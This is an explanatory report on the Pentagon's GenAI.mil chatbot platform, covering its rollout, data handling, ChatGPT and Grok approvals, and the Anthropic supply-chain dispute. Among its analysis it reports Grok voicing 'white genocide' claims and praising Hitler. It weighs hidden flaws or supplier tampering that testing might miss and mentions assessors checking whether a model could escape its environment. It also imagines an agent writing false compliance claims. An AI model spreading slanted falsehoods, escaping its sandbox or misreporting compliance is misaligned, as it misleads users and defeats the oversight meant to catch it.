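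A military reservist used Gemini to produce 60-day training plans. They were usable but lacked the proper doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop", or generic filler. The reservist still expected to save time. Such flaws would be expected from a general commercial model, and CamoGPT's developers had hoped to fix them by giving the Army its own model.

By contrast, a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force had decided not to use the site until someone explained which tasks it was for. The defense official who criticised the web content also called the platform a collection of separate commercial products that would lock the department in, and said people were "furious" that it could do less than NIPRGPT. Much of the article's technical criticism comes from this official, who may have had ties to the older systems. Another critic, Tyler Saltsman, said on the record that commercial models'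 training data is opaque. He runs EdgeRunner AI, which sells AI to the military and so competes for the same work.

Even the people who liked the tool told DefenseScoop that users must check its output. The U.S. Marine Corps made this a rule in January. Its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) makes users accountable for anything they produce with the system. That is clear enough for a memo, but harder to apply to the cases that worried some interviewees, such as a risk assessment for a rifle range, where the person signing may not notice that a hazard is missing.

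### Who can read what staff type

Several interviewees wanted to know where their prompts went, and whether Google would train its commercial models on them. Google Cloud (2025) promised at the launch that data from the platform is "never used to train Google's public models". That wording could in principle allow Google to train a separate model for government, but its general cloud terms, set out in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, rule out training any model on a customer's data without permission.

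Under the same general terms, Google keeps recent inputs and outputs in memory for up to 24 hours to speed up replies, unless the customer turns this off. It may also log prompts from customers on its standard contract to check for abuse, though they can ask for an exemption. Google does not say there which of these terms apply to the Defense Department, which may well have negotiated its own.

For most staff, the more likely reader of their chats is their employer. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, and the Air Force logged and audited all interactions on NIPRGPT. The Department of the Air Force's FAQ for NIPRGPT reproduced the government's notice to users, under which the authorities may monitor, search and seize what people type, for purposes that include misconduct and counterintelligence investigations. GenAI.mil runs on the same unclassified network, so the same probably applies to its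 users. The notice makes an exception for privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy, but this does not cover a soldier who asks Gemini for advice about a grievance.

Prompts can also become official records. In an August 2025 memorandum, the U.S. Army (2025) told the owners of its AI systems to capture prompts and generated text as potential records, and noted that the public may request those that qualify under the Freedom of Information Act. The memorandum applies to the Army and may not cover a platform run by another part of the department, but it suggests that a chat about government business is more like an official email than a private search.

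IL5 approval adds protection against outsiders by requiring the cloud service to keep the department's data separate from other customers' data. Google does this with software controls inside its commercial data centres, while some competitors use physically separate data centres. The approval does not cover the accuracy of answers, and it does not prevent a user from pasting in a Secret document.

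It also does not solve the problem of aggregation, another concern in the Air Force's FAQ. Pieces of information that are harmless separately can become sensitive together. A ship's fuel order, its crew's leave dates and a change to its mail address might each be unclassified, but a chatbot's summary of all three could reveal a deployment. Saltsman worried that people tend to paste in too much because more context usually produces a better answer.

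It is hard to tell from outside how individual features were approved. In September 2026 Google still listed its Deep Research agent and its no-code agent builder as under DISA review for IL4. But GenAI.mil had already been offering both at the higher IL5, deep research since at least January and the agent builder since the spring. The department may have its own approvals that Google Cloud's general guide omits, or the responsible official may have accepted the risk in an ATO.

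The rules on personal data have changed the most. In January, the U.S. Marine Corps barred all personally identifiable information from the site, as the Air Force had done with NIPRGPT. The tasks people described to DefenseScoop in December included awards packages and performance reviews, which are hard to write without names and service histories. Under the Marine Corps rule, users must leave those details out of what they enter.

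Navy guidance still included the ban at the end of August, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). But by late November, *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, on Semper Admin Portal, a guidance site for Marines, listed 36 permitted categories, including Social Security numbers, biometrics and religious preference. Protected health information remains prohibited, although "medical information" is permitted, and many clerks will struggle with the distinction. The new rule makes the tool much more useful for personnel work, but a breach could now expose the details identity thieves want most.

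Whether GenAI.mil made the department's data safer depends on what people used before. SOAA reports that Emilia Probasco, a Navy veteran and former Pentagon official, argued that some staff were probably already using AI on their home computers and that a secure site was an improvement. Task Force Lima had made the same argument about NIPRGPT. The argument is sound for people who switched from public chatbots, but it doesn't apply to those who switched from NIPRGPT or CamoGPT, which already had IL5 protection.

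### From several chatbots to one

The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026 but did so on 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. It acknowledged in a memo to staff that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need". Chat histories and workspaces were lost, and uploaded files did not transfer automatically. The memo told users to save anything that existed only in NIPRGPT, but DefenseScoop found that the Air Force had given them no export tool. Anyone who had built up a workspace over 18 months had to copy material out by hand over the Christmas holidays.

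The Marine Corps followed on 21 January, adopting GenAI.mil as its official platform. It had no chatbot of its own and had relied on other services' instead. Its AI lead, Capt. Christopher Clark, called GenAI.mil the "first true enterprise solution" for Marines, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform*. Commands that want to buy or build an alternative now need approval from the Corps' deputy commandant for information. Marines may still use CamoGPT for its approved purposes.

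In a memorandum of 28 January, the Navy Department's acquisition chief and chief information officer ordered all Navy and Marine Corps commands to move their generative AI work on controlled unclassified information (CUI) to GenAI.mil by 30 April, according to CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026). Around the same time, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the Air Force and Space Force had adopted the site and were "phasing out legacy AI systems", Executive Gov reports.

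DefenseScoop could therefore count five of the six branches as signed up by 2 February. The exception, the Coast Guard, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, though its members can use GenAI.mil too. Every service inside the Defense Department had thus signed up within eight weeks. They had little choice, because Hegseth had already ordered all their people to use the platform, so their quick adoption is weak evidence that they favoured it.

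The Army joined GenAI.mil but gave up little of what it already had. It returned CamoGPT to research, where its developers test agents, and kept the Ask Sage workspace, which by January offered more than 23 commercial models. Army users could still compare answers from several companies' models while GenAI.mil had only Gemini. Air Force users who had depended on NIPRGPT had only one supplier until the end of August, which somewhat supports the official's earlier warning about lock-in.

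For those eight months, the platform's quality depended on how quickly Google could update it. In April the department moved to Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable model. Karen Dahut of Google told Nextgov/FCW that GenAI.mil's users were "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers. That delay was short for military software, but nearly twice the 30-day target Hegseth had set in January. Users had, however, already been trying a preview version for several weeks.

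Google then closed the gap at least once, when its lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash reached GenAI.mil on the day of its public release, according to Jonathan Hudgins of Google Public Sector in AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored. Hudgins said this was possible because Google separates government data by software, so it can run the same system for the military as for everyone else instead of maintaining a second copy.

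## ChatGPT and Grok: from announcement to launch

Google could update Gemini quickly because it already had an approved product on GenAI.mil. Companies without one waited much longer to get onto the site. The department signed an agreement with xAI on 22 December 2025, and Grok became available to staff on 31 August 2026, 252 days later. ChatGPT arrived the same day, 203 days after OpenAI and the department announced it on 9 February. When Stanley talked about new models at the end of June, both had been pending for months, and Grok was well overdue.

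### Missed dates and premature reports

The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* gave "early 2026" as the target for Grok. Hegseth brought this forward to January in his speech at SpaceX. Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, said in May that more models would come online within the next few months, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). His forecast was vaguer but turned out to be right. Kelley and Konkel reported in mid-June that OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT on the platform in early July. The company missed that date by about eight weeks, and neither OpenAI nor the department appears to have publicly explained why.

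In the meantime, many people thought the models were already available. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described ChatGPT as joining Grok and Gemini in February, as if Grok were already live. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* called ChatGPT a "recent addition" more than half a year before its launch. In June, Constantin wrote that the Pentagon had added both ChatGPT and Grok.

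The official wording was no better, which partly excuses the reporters. In February, OpenAI wrote of "joining the other frontier AI labs on GenAI.mil", when Google was the only one there. In June, the CDAO was still describing the site on its web page as a source of models "like Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok". Even launch day was confusing, because Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* noted that nobody had yet announced a deployment of xAI's model, and the department announced one that same Monday.

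### Building a separate version

Work on a version of ChatGPT that could handle CUI began in February, according to Nextgov/FCW. A defense official told the site that such information cannot go into a commercial model, so engineers had to build a separate environment for it. In its February announcement, OpenAI said the system was in "authorized government cloud infrastructure".

A former defense official who had taken part in this kind of testing called the process "arduous". The team has to find the computing power, track users and their individual security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask it. Computing power may have been a large part of the problem, since the department wanted a service that could support more than 3 million people.

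Security approval runs alongside the building work. The US government's standard procedure for it is the Risk Management Framework, which leads to the ATO. For a product like ChatGPT Mil, the steps are roughly these:

1. The system's owner decides how sensitive the data will be. On GenAI.mil that means CUI at IL5.
2. The owner selects the security controls for that level, which are several hundred requirements on matters such as encryption, logins and record-keeping.
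3. The supplier and the department build the system to meet them.
4. The owner writes a security plan that explains how the system meets each requirement.
5. Assessors compare the plan with the real system and look for weaknesses.
6. The responsible official reads the results, then accepts the remaining risk, asks for repairs or refuses.
7. Staff monitor the system for as long as it runs, and send significant changes back for review.

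In September 2025 the department announced a successor to this framework that relies more on automation and constant monitoring, but people still have to build, test and approve the system.

The former official described having to satisfy both DISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, for GenAI.mil. DISA builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. A chatbot that can only return text has few ways to get out. The concern is more realistic for a model that can run code or open files, because a fault in the surrounding software could let it reach data outside its environment.

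### Was the approval slow?

The waits for ChatGPT and Grok between announcement and launch were not long by Stanley's standard of up to two years for an authorization to operate (ATO). They were 28% and 35% of that maximum, respectively. The waits are longer if counted from July 2025, when the CDAO announced the contracts. OpenAI and xAI then took more than 13 months to reach GenAI.mil, while Google, which had a contract from the same round, took five.

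Buying the technology was no longer the slow part. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the CDAO had cut the time to award one flexible type of contract from years to as little as 45 days. Hegseth had wanted security approval to speed up too, and in the January speech that Lopez reported, he listed authority to operate and testing among the barriers that "we are blowing up". But the model he had promised for that month arrived at the end of August.

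The delay may have been mostly engineering and testing, which a board that can waive rules can't do much to shorten. Or officials may have chosen not to waive rules that the board could have waived, perhaps because of security worries about Grok. The department has not published enough about either approval to show which explanation is right.

Updates are much easier than first launches. While OpenAI and xAI waited, the department added Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash in April (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). A new version of an approved product can keep the same logins, logs and network connections, so assessors have less to check. If so, much of the long wait went to one-time checks, and OpenAI and xAI should now be able to update their models faster.

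### Letting AI agents write the paperwork

The department's pilot project, in which AI agents draft compliance documents, mainly concerns the fourth step. GovCIO Media reported that Stanley complained at the summit about people having to "type out massive pages of documents every time". Language models suit much of this work. Products on GenAI.mil share a website and a security level, so much of one security plan should carry over to the next. An agent could adapt the old text and flag unanswered requirements.

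The time saved depends on how much of the two years is spent on writing. If the steps follow one another and writing takes 6 of the 24 months, agents that cut writing to one month would reduce the total to 19 months. If writing takes 18 months, the same agents would reduce the total to 7. In the first case, the pilot is a modest improvement, and the department would do better to hire more testers.

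The main danger is a plan that reads well but is wrong. For example, a system may be required to close people's accounts within a day of their leaving. The agent writes that the new system does this, copying from the plan for an earlier system. But the new system keeps contractors on a separate list that nobody updates, so their accounts stay open. A person writing the plan might well have asked the administrator how accounts get closed and found the problem. Assessors can still catch it in the fifth step, but they can't test everything equally thoroughly, and they will have more documents to review if drafting becomes easy.

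A sensible safeguard would be to make the agent attach evidence to every claim, such as the setting itself or a log entry, so that a reviewer can check it quickly. An agent that did this reliably might be better than the current system, since people also copy old text. In the remarks GovCIO Media reported, Stanley did not explain how the pilot checks what the agents write.

Stanley described his general approach to new technology as "get to 80%", find out what is broken, fix it and repeat. That works for a missing feature, because users notice and complain, but the first person to notice a security hole may be an attacker. An office that works this way therefore needs assessors who don't take the same approach. Stanley was not talking about the approval process specifically, though, and it would be unfair to assume that he wants plans that are 80% true.

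### What the two products offer

The department announced the products in separate releases, and both have approval for CUI at IL5.

| | ChatGPT Mil | Grok for Government |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | OpenAI | Starshield AI |
| Model at launch | GPT-5.4 Terra | Not named in the launch release |
| Main features | Chat, files, projects, custom GPTs, offline search | Auto, Fast and Expert modes, workspaces, projects, playbooks |
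| Uses the department suggested | Planning, policy, logistics, administration | Market research for procurement staff, supply chain management |

Vincent describes Starshield AI as one of xAI's Grok models, tailored for federal use. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, already used the name Starshield for satellite services that it sells to governments.

Custom GPTs are OpenAI's version of the agents that staff were already building with Gemini. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Vincent that staff could use them for repeatable jobs such as filling out travel forms. Projects keep the files and conversations from months of work in one place. The same person said the offline search gives detailed citations and can be "refreshed" with new information. It seems to search a stored collection instead of the live web, which would keep staff queries off the internet, but the answers could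 only be as recent as the last refresh.

Grok's modes let users choose between faster and more careful answers. In models of this type, a slower mode normally works through more intermediate steps before answering, while an automatic mode sets the speed to suit the question. The Department of War promoted the reusable playbooks as a way to "capture and scale institutional knowledge", and they seem to be closely related to custom GPTs.

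On paper, the two products are much alike, and both overlap with what Gemini already offered. The case for having all three is that the models differ in how well they do particular jobs, but there is little public evidence of this. One defense official told Nextgov/FCW that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for work with text. In September, Michael told reporters that military users had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT and Claude. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that those users were working in Maven, the department's battlefield command software. Michael also had an interest in showing that the switch away from Anthropic was going well.

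Another possible benefit is that users can check one model against another. Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by the Pentagon's own news service, that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". When the models disagree, users have a good reason to look something up. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, so all three may repeat the same outdated regulation.

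On launch day, OpenAI staff also suggested that Northern Command, which defends North America, might use ChatGPT to plan disaster relief with civilian agencies, and that logisticians might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance records. They were describing possible uses, not work already done.

### User data and "all lawful uses"

OpenAI promised in February to keep data from GenAI.mil inside the government environment and not to use it to train or improve its "public or commercial models". Like Google's promise about Gemini, this does not rule out using the data to train a model that only the government uses. Quiroz-Gutierrez interpreted it more broadly, as a promise not to train any of OpenAI's models on the data.

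The department made no such statement about Grok in its launch release. IL5's data separation requirement also applies to Starshield AI, and the contract may well forbid training on the department's data. But staff have less information about this than they do for the other two products, and spokespeople for xAI and SpaceX did not respond to Vincent's requests for comment on launch day.

OpenAI wrote that the models on GenAI.mil have protections "at the model and platform level" that promote robustness and reliability, "supporting all lawful uses". On the public ChatGPT, safeguards include refusing to help with something dangerous. A refusal can block a lawful request, for example when an instructor in chemical defense asks how a nerve agent spreads. If the military version supports every lawful use, it should answer. The safeguards OpenAI describes therefore seem meant mainly to make the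 system dependable, and less to limit what the military does with it.

TechRadar's *We believe the people responsible for defending the country should have access* interpreted the phrase as allowing the military "all lawful uses" of the chatbot. That is probably right under OpenAI's own rules, and it fits the contract language that Hegseth had ordered a month earlier and that Anthropic would not accept. But the department sets narrower limits of its own, including a ban on classified material.

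At the launch, Joe Larson, who runs OpenAI's government business, spoke of "meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions". OpenAI and Pentagon officials also told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. Neither the stated intent nor these practical limits would stop the department from later deciding to use the models for combat.

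When the department announced ChatGPT in February, DefenseScoop noted that officials had not addressed factual errors or the possibility of data leaks.

### The dispute over Grok

Democratic senators began objecting to Grok long before it reached GenAI.mil. In September 2025, Warren wrote to Hegseth that the department had awarded xAI its $200 million contract "under questionable circumstances" for a product that gave misinformation and antisemitic responses, DefenseScoop reported. Senator Jon Ossoff and five other Democrats cited reports of Holocaust denial, racist ideas and fake pornographic images of children, according to JNS's *Senate Democrats press Pentagon on reported plans to use Grok AI*.

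Warren wrote again in March 2026, after the department had agreed to put Grok on classified systems. She cited new reports that Grok had advised users on committing murders and terrorist attacks. She also cited a report that a classified NSA review had found "particular security concerns" that did not apply to other models. A summary of her letter (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026) mentions biased data, manipulation and private chats that leaked onto the internet.

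The department responded by praising Grok, although the senators had not questioned its competitiveness. Attack of the Fanboy, a site that mostly covers video games, quoted a statement that Grok "remains a competitive frontier model — no media spin can change that", and that the department looked forward to putting it on GenAI.mil "in the very near future". The Mainstream's *Warren questions Pentagon over xAI Grok access to classified systems* attributes the statement to the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell. Grok reached the platform more than five months later.

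Some of the objections to the public version of Grok apply much less to GenAI.mil. People who asked Grok for fake nude images were using a consumer app, often anonymously. A soldier on GenAI.mil logs in with an identity card on a monitored network, and the department's launch release doesn't list image generation among the features. Chats are also less likely to leak onto the open internet from a closed government environment.

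The reported NSA finding is harder to dismiss. If the former official's account of the testing is accurate, Grok had to get past the same agency to reach GenAI.mil. Either xAI fixed the problems, they concerned only classified use, or an official decided to accept them. Any of these would be normal in the approval process, but the department has not said publicly which happened. IL5 approval doesn't cover political slant either.

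Slant is a concern with Grok because of its history. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions and began publishing those instructions. Two months later Grok praised Hitler on X, the social network Musk also owns. xAI apologised and said a software change had made the chatbot echo X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours.

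The best argument for Grok is that, if xAI's explanations are right, both failures came from the instructions and software around the model, so a separately built military version need not inherit them. But the failures also show that small changes by the supplier can alter the answers to political questions overnight. Though this hardly matters to a supply clerk, it matters a lot to an officer drafting a briefing on unrest in a foreign country, who may not notice the change. The department could test for such changes cheaply by putting the same few hundred policy questions to all three models after every update and publishing the differences.

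The department seems to have changed its position on one part of the dispute, the use of posts from X. In its December announcement, the Department of War promised staff "real-time global insights from the X platform" and a "decisive information advantage". The launch release in August lists Grok's features without mentioning X. The department may have dropped the connection, postponed it, or left it out of the release, so Grok on GenAI.mil may not be able to read X.

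The original idea has some merit, because people post about an explosion or a closed port on X well before an official report appears. But governments and activists also plant false stories there, and a model that summarises a thousand posts can make a coordinated lie look like a consensus. If staff searched live posts about a particular harbour, the searches could also reveal the military's interest in it, unless the system worked from a copy of the posts.

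SecureWorld (2026), a cybersecurity news site, also reports on xAI's legal troubles. A British member of parliament has sued over sexual images that Grok allegedly made of her, and French prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation connected with deepfakes. Neither case is about the government product. They could become a problem for the department if xAI loses money or staff because of them, but the department could still use GenAI.mil's two other suppliers.

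That redundancy is the department's strongest general argument for adding Grok. In September Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model because, he said, the leading AI company changes every month. He was talking about classified systems, but GenAI.mil had also relied on a single model until ten days before. The argument supports having several suppliers but doesn't show that xAI should be one of them.

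### September to December

No further supplier appears to have joined GenAI.mil between September and early December 2026, although an official had told Breaking Defense in February that the site might "potentially" add a fourth model. Anthropic, whose Claude was the obvious candidate, remained in a legal dispute with the department. The person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent on launch day that GPT-5.6 Terra, then the company's latest model, would come "soon". ChatGPT Mil was therefore already behind the public version when it opened. The department does not seem to have announced the newer model's arrival.

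Adding models also did little for users whose complaints were about the site itself. At a conference in September, one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox or connect other software to it. The time comparison is one person's estimate, but those limits would apply equally to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

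News of later additions may be harder to find. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Stanley still runs it and has said its programmes will continue "uninterrupted". But in late November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and Mapes as leaders, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who held other senior posts.

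## Claude: the model that was planned and then excluded

When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that Anthropic's Claude would soon join Gemini there, as Vincent recalled in August. A contract clause kept it out, although it appeared closer to ready than the other planned models. The government had approved Claude for IL5 work in June 2025, more than a year before ChatGPT and Grok reached the site, and defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024.

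### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The dispute began with GenAI.mil, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the uncontested facts. In autumn 2025, the department and Anthropic started discussing Claude for the new platform. The department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and let military staff and contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth went on to require the same clause in every AI contract.

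Anthropic already gave the military looser terms than it gave the public, allowing work such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. During the talks it gave up most of the remaining restrictions, but it still would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and kill their targets without a person making the decision.

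Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email from 4 December to 4 March. Their messages were polite, but by January the argument had become public. In a long published essay, Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

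Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply what national defense needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

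Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. He gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That evening the company said it had heard nothing directly about the state of the talks and would go to court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

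The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday, and Anthropic received the letter on Wednesday. That Wednesday morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". By Friday, the department's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. The order covered the national security systems already running Claude and ended any prospect of adding Claude to GenAI.mil.

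### Who decides what the military may do with a model

The department's main argument is about democratic control. Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and the president and the defense secretary answer for how the military acts within them. If a company like Anthropic can forbid something the law permits, it sets a small part of military policy, though the public didn't elect it and can't vote it out.

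There is also a practical argument that terms like "mass surveillance" have unclear boundaries, and that an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for lawyers to settle what a contract means. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the limits, but only if the department called the company in real time to ask. If his account is right, the offer would have been little use in an emergency.

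Michael also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir, a data software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department the company had no objection to that use. Still, a military customer would understandably find such a question alarming.

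Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping that business while reserving control over lawful uses.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. After training and testing Claude, the company did not believe the model could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where one mistake can kill people. Manufacturers are usually expected to disclose the conditions under which they know their products fail.

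Its argument about surveillance was that the law has not kept up with the technology. An agency can lawfully hold millions of scattered records of where people travelled, what they bought and whom they called. Until recently, turning those records into a profile of every citizen would have taken an enormous staff, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. A language model could do much of that work cheaply, so "all lawful uses" permits something that Congress has never really considered.

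Amodei wrote that the department makes decisions about military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to reject Anthropic's terms. Keeping track of a different list of forbidden uses for each model on the platform would also be a nuisance. But neither point means that a company must sell without conditions, or that a company that refuses is a threat to security. The argument about outdated law is also strong, though a clause in one supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a new law because the department can buy from another supplier.

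The two limits would hardly have mattered on GenAI.mil. The site handles unclassified work, such as travel forms, that doesn't involve autonomous warfare. The surveillance limit was more likely to matter because the site can hold personal data, but officials have mostly promoted it for office work. The department gave up a useful office tool because it wanted the same clause everywhere, even though the restricted uses mostly belong on other systems.

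### What a supply-chain risk designation is for

In 2010, Congress worried that hostile governments might tamper with the technology the military buys. A foreign intelligence service could, for example, make a manufacturer hide code in a network switch that would later copy messages or shut the switch down. Congress let the defense secretary exclude such a supplier from sensitive purchases without the usual, slower procedure for banning a contractor. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

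Hegseth designated Anthropic under that law and a newer one. *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*, Tannenbaum's briefing for a law firm, describes the designation under the newer law as broader.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
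| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Much the same, but the list also includes "manipulate" |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, which alone reviews these cases |
| Position in December 2026 | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

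Under § 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, conclude in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would do, and explain that conclusion to congressional committees. The department's own rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

The older law applies only partly to other contractors. It covers technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, including technology a contractor must use to deliver such a system. It doesn't cover what a contractor buys incidentally. A company that builds command software around Claude would have to replace the model, but its personnel office could keep using Claude to write job advertisements. Hegseth's post on X would have banned that use too, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed him to ban it.

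Many companies reacted more strongly than the law required. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one of its partners switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose half to all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

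Contractors have reason to be cautious. MeriTalk reported in April that the label stops companies from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, so a company that keeps Claude for other work must be able to show that it keeps Claude out of its defense work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely. For a small firm, giving them up may well be cheaper than keeping records to prove the separation.

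### The August ruling against the government

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The government appealed, but the appeals court for the western states agreed to wait for the Washington case, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). Lin issued her full ruling on 27 August and decided nearly everything in Anthropic's favour.

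Lin's first ground was free speech. The government may choose its suppliers, but it may not punish a company for criticising it. The department argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and would have done the same if the company had kept quiet. Lin didn't believe this. The limits had been in force for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and nobody raised a supply-chain concern until the newspapers reported the dispute. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael cited the company's increasing hostility "through the press" as a reason for the higher risk.

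Lin also found that the department had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond before the penalties began.

She held that § 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to openly refusing a contract term. The department had also skipped its own safeguards. It had not explained why milder measures, such as ending its use of Claude, would fail. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although the rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

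The government's account of the danger had also changed. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. But Anthropic delivers a finished model that the department or its contractor runs on separate systems, where the company can't see the prompts, change the model or turn it off. A week later, Michael was worried instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

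That worry is harder to dismiss because, although the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, testers can try only a small share of the prompts a model might receive. A carefully hidden flaw could therefore go undetected. The same is true of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. Lin held that distrust without a concrete reason to expect sabotage did not meet the legal test.

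She set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and permanently barred the department and the other agencies responsible from enforcing the measures. She also refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and part of the ruling did not apply to some agencies because they had taken only interim steps.

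None of this required the department to use Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasised that the military remained free to choose another supplier. Even a complete victory would not have put the model on GenAI.mil.

### The September ruling and what followed

A week after Lin's decision, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin had no power over the § 4713 designation and the appeals court in Washington had refused to pause it in April. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reproduces the appeals court's order in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private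 company" against interfering with military technology during a war, and sided with the government.

The same judges upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. He held that the person doesn't need a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic decides how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the department can't protect itself by keeping an old version forever.

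He also accepted that the department could skip advance notice, because it had needed to act quickly and Anthropic had later argued its case and lost. He thought Hegseth was entitled to a "clean break" instead of a milder measure, and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deliberate deception because it takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give in to the secretary or risk the same label. This is a serious problem with the majority's reading, because Google, OpenAI and xAI also shape their models through training. If motive doesn't matter, little in the definition separates them from Anthropic except that they have not refused. Katsas could fairly answer that Congress chose the words "any person" and trusted the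 secretary to use them sensibly.

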